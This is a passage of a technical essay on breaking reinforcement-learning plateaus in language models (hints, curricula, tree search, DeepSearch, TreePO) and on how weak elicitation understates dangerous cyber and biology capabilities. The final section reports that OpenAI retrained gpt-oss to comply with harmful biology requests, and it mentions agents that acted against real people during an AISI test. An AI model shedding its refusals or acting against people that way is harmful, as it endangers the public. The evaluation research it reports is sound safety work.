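The self-written hints come from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model writes each hint itself, but only after reading a reference solution. The hint is a short plan that leaves out the answer. The method, SAGE, first tries each problem without a hint. If all the rollouts fail, it moves through three levels of increasingly detailed hints until a rollout succeeds. A hint can also be too strong. If it raises the success rate to 99 percent, more than 92 percent of groups of 8 contain only successes, so GRPO has no differences in reward to compare, just as when every rollout fails. A success rate near one half gives the best chance of a group with both successes and failures.

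On six mathematics tests taken without hints, SAGE scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than GRPO, depending on the model. Training took 2.3 times as long for the one model timed. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those same tests, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Hints that the model wrote during training worked better than hints it had written beforehand, even when it had ten different ones per problem. They also worked better than hints from GPT-5.2 in a competing method, although that method differed in other ways. The most useful hints may be those that suit the model's current ability.

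The techniques in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) reveal much less of the solution. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads each problem and names two techniques that might help, such as "generating functions", and nobody checks whether they are relevant. About half the rollouts get the problem with one technique named, and the rest get the problem alone. An extra term in the objective raises the probability of successful answers given the problem alone, so that the model learns to use the technique unprompted.

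Training with strategy names averaged 48.9 percent on five mathematics tests with 8 rollouts per problem. GRPO scored 45.4 percent with 8 rollouts and 48.7 percent with 32, at nearly three times the training compute. Its score fell to 45.1 percent with 64, so small differences between these runs mean little. In one problem, the decisive step was the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from its corners. Training with strategy names made the model use the formula often, while GRPO had sampled it only once. When naming a technique is enough to produce correct answers, poor exploration is a convincing explanation for the plateau, because the prompt contains none of the working.

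A curriculum adjusts the difficulty of the problems instead of changing the prompt. Cai and colleagues sort problems by the number of attempts the current model needs for its first success: 1, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, or more than 256. The teacher provides solutions to 20 problems, 10 just past the 32-attempt mark and 10 just past the 256-attempt mark. GRPO then trains the model on problems of varying difficulty, including enough solvable ones to provide a signal. They re-sort the problems after each round because some have become easier for the model.

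Across five models, the base versions left 538 evaluation problems unsolved in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, since 38 that the base versions had solved became unsolved. The counts are also uncertain, because the paper reports 86 unsolved problems at the start for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

The low starting scores raise a more serious doubt. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt, while Liao and colleagues measured 93.6 percent for a Qwen model half that size. A short token limit, an unsuitable prompt or something else in the set-up may have lowered the scores. The worked examples might then have taught the models to finish within the limit or format their answers correctly, which would raise pass@256 without teaching them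 any mathematics.

### Does guidance teach or reveal?

If a network is given part of a solution and later solves the same problem unaided, it was large enough to represent the solution all along, even if it learned something new from the help. But its success is weak evidence that it already had the ability, because the help may have taught it what it was missing. The opening of a solution may contain the only difficult idea, and a worked example may supply an entire method.

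The distinction also affects training. Agrawal and colleagues give a small example in which the model can choose between a shortcut and a sound method. The shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while the sound method works with probability β either way. If the model takes the shortcut with probability θ, its success rates are

with the hint: θ + (1 − θ)β,
without the hint: (1 − θ)β.

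Training with the hint pushes θ towards 1, where the success rate without the hint is zero. In the maze, an agent that always starts with the key could learn to walk straight to the door, which doesn't work when it has to find the key first. Including problems without hints, as POPE does, counteracts this only once the model solves some of them.

The remedy also measures how much a success depends on the help. It divides each answer's probability given the problem alone by its probability given the problem with help. This ratio is close to zero for an answer that merely repeats the hint and near 1 for one the model might have written anyway. Averaged over the successful helped answers, the ratio is p/q, where p is the success rate without help and q is the rate with it. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, the average is 0.002, so nearly all the successes depend on the help.

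Multiplying each advantage by this ratio makes unaided success the training target, but on a very hard problem a full correction would remove almost all the credit for helped successes. Agrawal and colleagues use a much gentler correction, applying the ratio to each token separately instead of multiplying it over the whole answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the corrected method averaged 31.7 percent on three held-out tests, compared with 30.3 percent for their version of POPE and 27.8 percent for plain GRPO.

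Held-out problems are the most important control, because repeated training on a few hundred problems can teach the model their answers. In a single run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the POPE version raised unaided success on the hard training problems from 0.3 to 6.1 percent, while the corrected method reached 1.3 percent. On the held-out tests, the corrected method scored 25.2 percent, the POPE version 24.0 percent, and plain GRPO 23.5 percent. Most of the POPE version's advantage on the training problems therefore did not carry over to new ones. POPE's own gains on HMMT 2025 are better evidence of general learning, though they don't show that the model had the ability before training.

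To test whether the content of a hint matters, one could give the model an opening of the same length from the solution to a different problem, with the same instruction. If success rises as much as with the correct opening, the change of prompt must have made the model try something different, and the opening can't have taught it the missing step. In a related comparison by Lee and colleagues, technique names picked at random worked better than names selected because they had produced the best results, which suggests that variety matters more than finding the best hint. But the random names came from the list for that problem, so they were probably relevant.

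Gradually reducing the help shows whether the model still depends on it. A test that takes little compute keeps the weights fixed and measures the success rate with 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent of the solution, as in the table for models A and B. Repeating the test after training shows how much less help the model needs. SAGE produces similar evidence automatically, because it gives a hint only after every unaided rollout has failed. As a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained, the number of problems that needed hints fell steadily, so the model was solving more of them without help. The run passed through its 15,000 problems about four times, so some of that improvement may come from memorized answers. Counting how many unseen problems need hints would separate memorization from improved ability.

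## Using search to test and to break a plateau

Giving a model the opening of a solution works only if someone already has the solution. A search procedure can use the stalled network itself to look for one. It saves partial attempts and continues the promising ones in different ways. In the maze, a single rollout that takes a wrong turn at the nineteenth fork fails despite eighteen correct choices, but a search can return to that fork and take the other branch. Any solutions it finds can become training data.

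### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

Chess programs traditionally looked ahead by making sure they considered every move. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes how Monte Carlo tree search broke with this approach in 2006 by sampling some moves and deliberately missing others, which worked much better in Go. The method builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, and it repeats four steps:

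1. Select: start at the root and follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: add one or more new nodes there.
3. Evaluate: estimate how good the new state is, either by playing on to the end or by asking a network that predicts the outcome.
4. Back up: update the average value of every node on the path with the result.

The usual rule for selection is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It gives each child node s the score

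UCT(s) = Q(s) + λ √(ln N_parent / N(s)),

where Q(s) is the average value found below the node, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and λ sets how strongly the search favours neglected nodes. Suppose a search has passed a junction in the maze 20 times, values run from 0 to 1, and λ is 1.

| Corridor | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | UCT score |
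|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 1.32 |

C looks worst so far, but the search selects it because two visits are weak evidence. If the new evaluation is 0, C's score drops to 1.07 and the next visit goes to B. With λ = 0.2, the search would have selected A instead.

Most of the benefit comes from the average values. If every evaluation is 0 until the agent reaches the chest, only the exploration term differs between nodes, and the search spreads its visits evenly. With 20 forks before the door, a search that never repeats a route still needs about half a million attempts on average, compared with a million for random guessing. If an evaluation showed after each fork whether the choice was right, 40 tries would be enough.

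### Search as policy improvement

Search can also supply the training targets for the network that guides it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used this idea to train AlphaGo Zero in 2017, starting from random play and without human games. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. Before each move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 simulations of the four steps, and then picked a move in proportion to how often the search had visited it. Training minimised

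loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual winner, v the predicted one, π(a) the share of visits that move a received, p(a) the network's own probability for it, and the last term keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, and the search visits them 1,200, 300 and 100 times. The new targets are the shares of visits, 75, 19 and 6 percent, so the update favours the first move even if the program loses the game. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better targets. GRPO, by contrast, learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail.

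After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, so the whole difference comes from search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to winning 75 percent of games. If the scale is taken literally, the odds in a game between the two would be more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

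The ratings show that the network's judgements of single moves and positions were good enough to support much stronger play, but not that the network could have played at 5,185 alone. Silver and colleagues had trained it for 40 days to imitate the search, and it still fell far short. A network of that size may be unable to do in one evaluation what a search does in thousands, or it may always lag behind because the search improves along with it.

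The team also trained four architectures on the same set of games from AlphaGo Zero and gave each the same five seconds of search time. Switching to a residual network, a more modern design, added over 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and outcome prediction in one network added roughly 600 more. Part of the second gain came from speed, since a combined network can run more simulations in the same time. Even so, better data alone would not have brought the old architecture up to the new one's level under this training procedure.

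### Go-Explore

AlphaGo Zero alternates between searching and learning, so a failure in one soon affects the other. *Go-Explore* (2019) separates them completely. Its first phase uses no neural network. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached in a game, each represented by a coarse, shrunken version of the screen. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that moment, tries random actions from there, and adds any new places it reaches. In the second phase, a network learns from the best routes and must handle randomness in the game.

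Go-Explore's first phase averaged 57,439 points on a deterministic version of Montezuma's Revenge, a game where many learning agents score close to zero. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), passed the human record of 1.2 million. Random actions were enough to discover new areas once the program could return to places it had already reached.

The second phase, learning, used more compute than the first. It failed in a run with one demonstration and succeeded with ten. Someone who saw only the failed run might have blamed the network's size, when the cause was too few demonstrations. These results are consistent with Berseth's finding that agents leave good rollouts in this game unused.

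Search also finds faults in an environment. *Go-Explore* discovered a little-known bug in the game's treasure room. Before training, the team had to filter out the rollouts that triggered it. In *First return, then explore*, a variant that uses a trained policy to return to earlier places learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing a life carried no penalty.

### What success and failure of a search mean

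To use search as a test, researchers run it with the stalled network on problems the network cannot solve on its own, train the network on what the search finds, and then evaluate the network without search.

| Search | Training on its finds | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Unaided score rises | The agent rarely produced the better behaviour or gave it the wrong credit |
| Succeeds | Unaided score stays flat | Too few finds, or a problem with capacity, plasticity or optimisation |
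| Fails | Nothing to train on | Inconclusive |

A success in the first column means that the network's knowledge of single steps was not limiting performance. If training on the successful examples from search then fails, the easiest check is to add more of them, with more variety, as the single-demonstration failure suggests. After that, training a fresh network of the same size on the same examples, and then a larger one, helps distinguish lost plasticity from a lack of capacity.

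A failed search is inconclusive because it can only choose among steps that the network proposes. AlphaGo Zero's exploration term is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for a move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. If two moves look equally good but have probabilities of 40 percent and 0.1 percent, the search will not try the second until it has visited the first about 400 times.

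The two models from the hint experiment behave very differently under search. Model A finds the first of five steps in 0.15 percent of attempts and completes each later step 90 percent of the time, while model B completes each step 25 percent of the time. Suppose the search samples eight versions of each step and a perfect judge keeps a correct one if one exists.

| | Eight independent attempts | Search with eight versions of each step |
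|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Model B | 0.8% | 59% |

Both columns require 40 sampled steps, eight versions of each of five steps. Without the judge, the search would have to keep every version, and five steps would produce 8⁵, or 32,768, complete answers. Search greatly helps the model that is unreliable throughout but hardly helps the one that is missing one idea, which needs only a short hint. A failed search is therefore a reason to try hints, not evidence of a capacity limit.

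A successful search needs checking as well. If an automatic checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, a search that submits 200 wrong answers has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Reading the accepted solutions or running them through a stricter checker guards against such false positives.

### DeepSearch on a stalled language model

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to a language model at a known plateau. It started from the ProRL project's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model averaged 61.70 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, and further ordinary training barely raised that score.

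Each node in their tree is a piece of reasoning of up to 256 tokens. An expansion samples eight continuations, and a path can be up to 64 nodes deep. UCT compares continuations of the same node. To decide where to work next, the method compares all the open ends of the tree at once, which the paper calls frontier selection. The priority of an open end is

F(s) = λ₁ tanh(Q_parent(s)) + λ₂ H(s) + λ₃ √(depth / maximum depth),

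where Q_parent is the average value of the node's parent and H is the network's uncertainty there. The final version uses λ₁ = 0.4, λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 0.01. The depth term can never exceed 0.01, so it mostly breaks ties between nodes whose parents look equally good.

When an expansion produces no correct answer, the method backs up a value of −1 along the failed path with the lowest average entropy, which is the model's most confident mistake. It backs up +1 along paths that reach a correct answer. In both cases, later steps receive more of the value than earlier ones, and any step that has been part of a correct solution keeps a value of at least zero. In the published pseudocode, a problem contributes training data only after its search has produced a correct answer.

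Search takes too much compute to run on every problem, so Wu and colleagues kept only those the model failed on all four attempts (their cutoff was a success rate below 25 percent). This is a loose definition of hard, since a model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time will still fail all four attempts about a quarter of the time. The method also stores correct solutions, so when a solved problem comes up again, training reuses its stored solution alongside ordinary rollouts instead of repeating the search.

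The stored solutions provide a small version of the test in the table above. By the fifth round, 8,723 problems remained in the hard set, and the search had solved 2,894 of them at some point. The trained model still failed all four unaided attempts at each of these 2,894 problems. Four attempts are too few to tell whether it had learned from the search's solutions, because a model whose success rate on a problem had climbed from 0.1 to 10 percent would still fail all four about two thirds of the time.

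After 50 training steps, the average score was 62.95 percent.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08 |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95 |

The paper's headline figure, 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours, comes from comparing the last two rows. But the 1,883-hour run's score had already peaked, and compared with the 789-hour run, DeepSearch uses 2.4 times fewer GPU-hours. The 326-hour run is the most useful control because it uses about the same number of GPU-hours as DeepSearch and shares its training configuration. DeepSearch scores 1.17 points higher than that run.

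That lead is small. With 32 attempts per problem, sampling error alone can reach about 0.4 points on each average, so the test probably detected a real difference between these two sets of weights. It is less certain that a second training run would reproduce the lead. Khatri and colleagues treated differences below 2 points between runs as noise, although they used a different model and measure.

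### Exploration, credit assignment or filtering

DeepSearch changes the rollouts, the credit for each step and the choice of problems, and any of the three could explain the gain. Wu and colleagues built the method up piece by piece and reported the score at each stage:

| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70 | |
| Simple tree search | 60.27 | −1.43 |
| New backup rule, same credit for every step of a rollout | 61.38 | +1.11 |
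| Separate credit for each step | 61.85 | +0.47 |
| Credit normalised by mean and standard deviation | 62.27 | +0.42 |
| Credit normalised by mean only | 62.32 | +0.05 |
| Frontier selection | 62.95 | +0.63 |

Adding search in its simplest form made the model worse than no further training at all. The version that isolates exploration best is the one with the new backup rule, because it takes its rollouts from a tree but gives every step of a rollout the same credit, as GRPO does. It scored 61.38, slightly below ordinary training at about the same cost. Changes to the credit then added 0.94 points, and frontier selection added 0.63. (The paper calls frontier selection the largest single improvement, but its own figures give that place to the new backup rule.)

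Another comparison points towards credit. Replacing the most confident mistake with a randomly chosen failed path lowered the final score from 62.95 to 62.09, and using the least confident one lowered it to 61.90. So more than half of the improvement over the starting model depended on which failures the method used.

Frontier selection also explored better than plain UCT in a direct comparison. On 1,200 extremely hard problems, the average reward of a search path was −0.82 with plain UCT and −0.65 with frontier selection. Since the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, the share of correct paths rose from 9 to about 17.5 percent, with a tenth fewer iterations. Adding a bonus for uncertain steps lowered the share to 10.5 percent, although those searches also stopped after half as many iterations.

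None of the ablations isolates the filtering or the stored solutions. Two more runs would help. One would train with plain rollouts on the same filtered problems, storing and reusing correct answers in the same way. The other would combine frontier selection with equal credit for every step. So far, better credit assignment has somewhat more support than better exploration, and the contribution of filtering is unknown. The individual changes are also small enough that repeated runs could change their order.

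The network stayed the same size throughout, so if the gain is real, a capacity limit in the strict sense did not hold the starting model at 61.70.

### Search and plain sampling at equal compute

A search uses more compute per problem than a standard group of rollouts, so a fair comparison gives the same compute to more independent rollouts. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for generating answers. Its method first writes several complete answers, then returns to the tokens where the model was most uncertain and writes new endings from there.

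A new ending takes fewer tokens than a full answer because it reuses an opening. If forks fall at random points, an ending takes half as many tokens as a full answer on average. In the main setting, each of six trees has one full answer and four new endings, so it yields five answers with the tokens of 1 + 4 × ½ = 3. The six trees together yield 30 answers with the tokens of 18, which nearly matches the measured figure of 17.9.

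Hou and colleagues compared this tree search with 16 independent answers on 500 competition problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. The trees solved 56.9 percent and independent sampling 52.4 percent, though the trees used 12 percent more tokens. In a larger test, the trees solved 71.0 percent with 2 percent fewer tokens than 64 independent answers, which solved 67.4 percent. The tree for that test was the best of several shapes that used similar numbers of tokens, and the other shapes beat independent sampling by only 1 to 2 points. Forking at random tokens gave more than half the gain in both tests but used more tokens. Classic Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling because it generates answers in many small steps.

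The comparison depends on how compute is measured. The team reports that its trees take about twice as long to generate as independent answers, because current software is not built for them. Quadrupling the independent answers from 16 to 64 raised the solve rate by 15 points, or about 7.5 points per doubling. Given as much time as the trees, independent sampling might therefore have reached a solve rate of about 60 percent, higher than that of the trees.

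The training results also depended on what was held equal. With a 14-billion-parameter model and similar numbers of generated tokens, tree-based training averaged 44.5 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6 percent for ordinary training. But the tree version learned from 30 answers per problem, while the ordinary version learned from 16. When the team trained on only 16 of the 30 tree answers, the score fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of ordinary training. Although the trees also supplied step-level credit, most of the benefit apparently came from getting more training answers out of the same number of generated tokens.

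Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain in *TreePO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with 16 rollouts per problem and scored it by majority vote over 16 answers. Ordinary GRPO reached 46.63 percent, and GRPO with tree-shaped rollouts reached 54.61 percent. Assigning credit based on the tree's branches and branching more at the start raised this to 58.21 percent. However, the tree run was far more stable than the volatile GRPO run, and the tree procedure also cuts off answers that start repeating themselves. Some of the 8-point gain from tree-shaped rollouts may therefore come from avoiding unstable training rather than finding better solutions.

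*TreePO* also reports faster generation, the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found. The speedup comes from computing shared openings once and extending many branches in parallel. Sampling answers from the trained model took 22 percent fewer GPU-hours, and accuracy fell only from 58.21 to 58.06 percent. A narrower tree took 43 percent fewer GPU-hours but lowered accuracy to 54.67 percent.

More varied branching did not by itself improve accuracy. When the team gave extra branches to low-probability paths, the model's output became more varied and longer, and its accuracy was the lowest of any version tested. The entropy bonuses that Qu and colleagues tried on hard problems failed in a similar way.

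| Comparison | Held equal | Plain sampling | Tree sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, problems solved at least once | Generated tokens, within 12% | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| The same, larger budget | Generated tokens, within 2% | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| Hou and colleagues, score after training | Generated tokens, roughly | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| The same, fewer tree answers | Answers used for training | 41.6 | 41.3 |
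| *TreePO*, score after training | Rollouts per problem | 46.63 | 54.61 |
| Wu and colleagues, score after training | GPU-hours | 61.78 | 62.95 |

The plain runs in the last row add training steps, not rollouts per problem. *BroRL* (2025) instead raises the number of independent rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, without building a tree. It appears to start from the same stalled model, with an average of 61.69 percent in mathematics. Longer training with 16 rollouts raised the average to 62.08, but it then slipped to 62.02. Wu and colleagues list the same scores for their two longest ordinary runs. *BroRL* reports that training with 512 rollouts did better than training with 16, using a comparable total number of samples and fewer GPU-hours.

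This result weakens the case that breaking the plateau required structured search. It isn't clear that it required more exploration either, since the same total number of samples yields the same number of successes on average, whatever the group size. Larger groups may help because they make each update less noisy. A direct comparison would train with DeepSearch and with large groups from the same checkpoint, on the same problems and for the same number of GPU-hours.

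### Search in training during 2026

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree search as a way for language models to explore, alongside temperature sampling, entropy bonuses and curricula. AlphaGo Zero remains the clearest example of a large system built around tree search. The method is harder to use with language models because they have far more possible continuations at each step and usually no reliable way to predict the outcome halfway through. Hou and colleagues note that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, gained almost nothing from a separate model trained to score intermediate steps.

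Newer methods address particular weaknesses. *CATPO* (2026) tries to repair trees that give no learning signal, using written critiques of the failed attempts. *SIPO* (2026) trains agents that look up information. It builds on a tree-sampling method that returns to steps the model found surprising, but penalizes steps that already have many alternatives so that one surprising step doesn't use up the whole budget.

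*TreeFlex* (2026) lets the model choose which node of its own search to resume. GRPO treats the entire search as one rollout, with no separate reward for the tree's shape. This complicates the test because the policy now also determines where to search. If such an agent stalls, the network may be proposing poor steps or returning to the wrong nodes. Running the same network with a fixed node-selection rule such as UCT would help distinguish the two.

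## How weak elicitation understates dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In these dangerous capability evaluations, a model attempts a set of tasks, and its score helps the developer decide whether and how to release it. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or that the evaluators failed to bring out an ability it has. A plateau in training is ambiguous in the same way, but misreading a low evaluation score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

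Elicitation is the prompting, tools, compute and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation.

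In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two models in the title broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Those failures alone show only that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely or never succeeds under the conditions of that test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

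### Evaluation choices that lower a score

Several common choices in an evaluation can hide an ability, and most have a counterpart among the causes of a training plateau.

| Evaluation choice | How it lowers the score | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Rare successes don't appear | An exploration-bound agent |
| Short token budget | The run ends before the model has finished | Truncated rollouts |
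| Poor tools | The model can't take a step that the task requires | The turn limit in Verma's search agent |
| No fine-tuning | The model rarely uses a skill that a little training would bring out | A stuck model that needs a hint or a curriculum |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | A policy that never tries the better behaviour |

The number of attempts matters because an attacker may be able to try far more often than an evaluator does. Under the 3/n bound, a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of 3 percent, which would give an attacker about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts.

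Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to restrict an agent's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, but tightened that access after agents acted against real people during a test. The change makes testing safer but may also lower scores on tasks where the internet helps.

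The effects of these obstacles can multiply. Suppose a model refuses half of the tasks, the token budget is large enough for half of the rest, and the tools work in half of the remaining runs. If the model succeeds in 80 percent of runs without these obstacles, it scores 10 percent overall. Removing any one obstacle raises the score only to 20 percent, while removing all three raises it to 80 percent. Evaluators who try improvements one at a time could therefore conclude that the model is close to its limit.

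### Token budgets in cyber evaluations

The most extensive recent measurements of the elicitation gap concern token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' 80 percent time horizons for hacking tasks. This horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress over the past year also appeared faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60 percent steeper.

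A fixed token budget limits performance most on long tasks. AISI finds that the number of tokens a task needs grows as a power of the time a person takes to do it, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. In one simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

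However, a twentyfold increase in the budget lengthened the time horizon only about sevenfold. If the budget were the only limit, the horizon should have grown at least twentyfold by this relationship. The shortfall suggests that the models fail many longer tasks for other reasons.

The gain from larger budgets varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran each task five times per condition, let the model submit repeated answers, and counted a run as successful if any answer was right. The table gives the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity when the budget rose from its usual level to the level they tested.

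| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

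The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is a clearer exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain came from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, the success-rate curves of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its final slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. With five runs on each puzzle, one more success in 355 runs adds 0.28 points, so two more successes during the last doubling are enough to count a curve as rising. This strict rule makes sense when missing a dangerous ability would be a serious mistake, but it means that a curve described as "still rising" may have gained very little.

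A flat curve can also have different causes. In the 20-hour simulated attack, both the oldest and the newest model tested levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get far, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped, but letting the models submit more than once raised the share of successful runs by 14 percentage points. So a score that has stopped improving with one kind of elicitation may still improve with another.

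A single run can be inexpensive even with a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the tests could not separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

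### Large gains from modest effort

Smaller projects suggest that closing part of the gap doesn't require a government institute's resources. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used at most 8 GPU-hours, worth less than $36, to improve an agent built on an open model with 32 billion parameters, without help from stronger models or outside experts. The agent began with an average score of 0.58 on 36 hacking puzzles written for high-school students. The best method raised this by more than 40 percent, to above 0.8.

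Part of that gain comes from retries, because the starting score allows one attempt (pass@1) and the best result allows several (pass@k). The gain still matters for an attacker who can retry freely, but it doesn't mean the agent became 40 percent better at a single attempt.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple agent solved 95 percent of the full collection from which these puzzles come. Earlier teams had reported 29, 40 and 72 percent. This comparison exaggerates the elicitation gap because the teams used different models. They also excluded different numbers of unsolvable puzzles.

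A comparison within the study that uses the same model throughout is more informative. With only GPT-4o, the original set-up solved 43 of 85 puzzles (about 51 percent) in up to ten attempts each. A version of the final agent that also used only GPT-4o solved 79 (about 93 percent) in up to five attempts each, although each attempt could be three times as long. Because the model's weights were the same, the improvement came from better elicitation.

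Memorized answers may have helped, since the agent sometimes submitted the solution to an unrelated puzzle. When Turtayev and colleagues asked it to answer without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. But GPT-4o would have memorized the same answers in both set-ups, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the 36-puzzle gain.

The study also shows why testing one change at a time can be misleading. The best agent solved 81 puzzles, and undoing any single improvement to its set-up, while keeping the same main model, lowered that total by 2 to 8. Each of these drops is much smaller than the difference between the original agent and the final one.

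### Reinforcement learning as a worst-case test

Prompting and larger budgets leave the weights unchanged. But when a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough compute can train the model further, and the developer can't undo the release. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate what such training could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the 120-billion-parameter version as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

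For biology, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests and for answering biology questions correctly, with a web browser available. Scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. The researchers attribute the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability.

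The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the team had created training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It performed about as well as o3 on tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

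The team trained a second copy of the model on 264 hacking competition puzzles and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, the model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Many failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

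OpenAI has unusually strong training methods, so an attacker with similar data and a similar approach would probably not have done much better. But this lack of progress doesn't show that the model was too small to represent better behaviour. A model learns little through reinforcement learning from puzzles it almost never solves, and this model needed hints in the simulated networks, which suggests that finding the right step was part of the difficulty. It also made poor use of the hints, so better exploration alone might not have been enough.

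Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have missed some ability. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their tools were simple. OpenAI had also filtered the original training data to reduce hazardous biological knowledge, so more training on the missing texts might improve the model in ways that rewarding correct answers can't. But gpt-oss matched o4-mini on biology tests after seeing about half as much biological data, which suggests that the filtering made little difference. The two models probably differ in other ways too.

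The team tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning on the hacking tasks, and only repeated attempts added more than four percentage points. They extrapolated the pass@k curve and estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles within 367 attempts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. The group could reach this conclusion without knowing the model's true ceiling, as long as the score was far enough below the threshold that better elicitation would be unlikely to close the distance. Deciding how far is enough is a matter of judgement when nobody knows how much the score understates the model's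 capability.

### Tests in which the true ability is known

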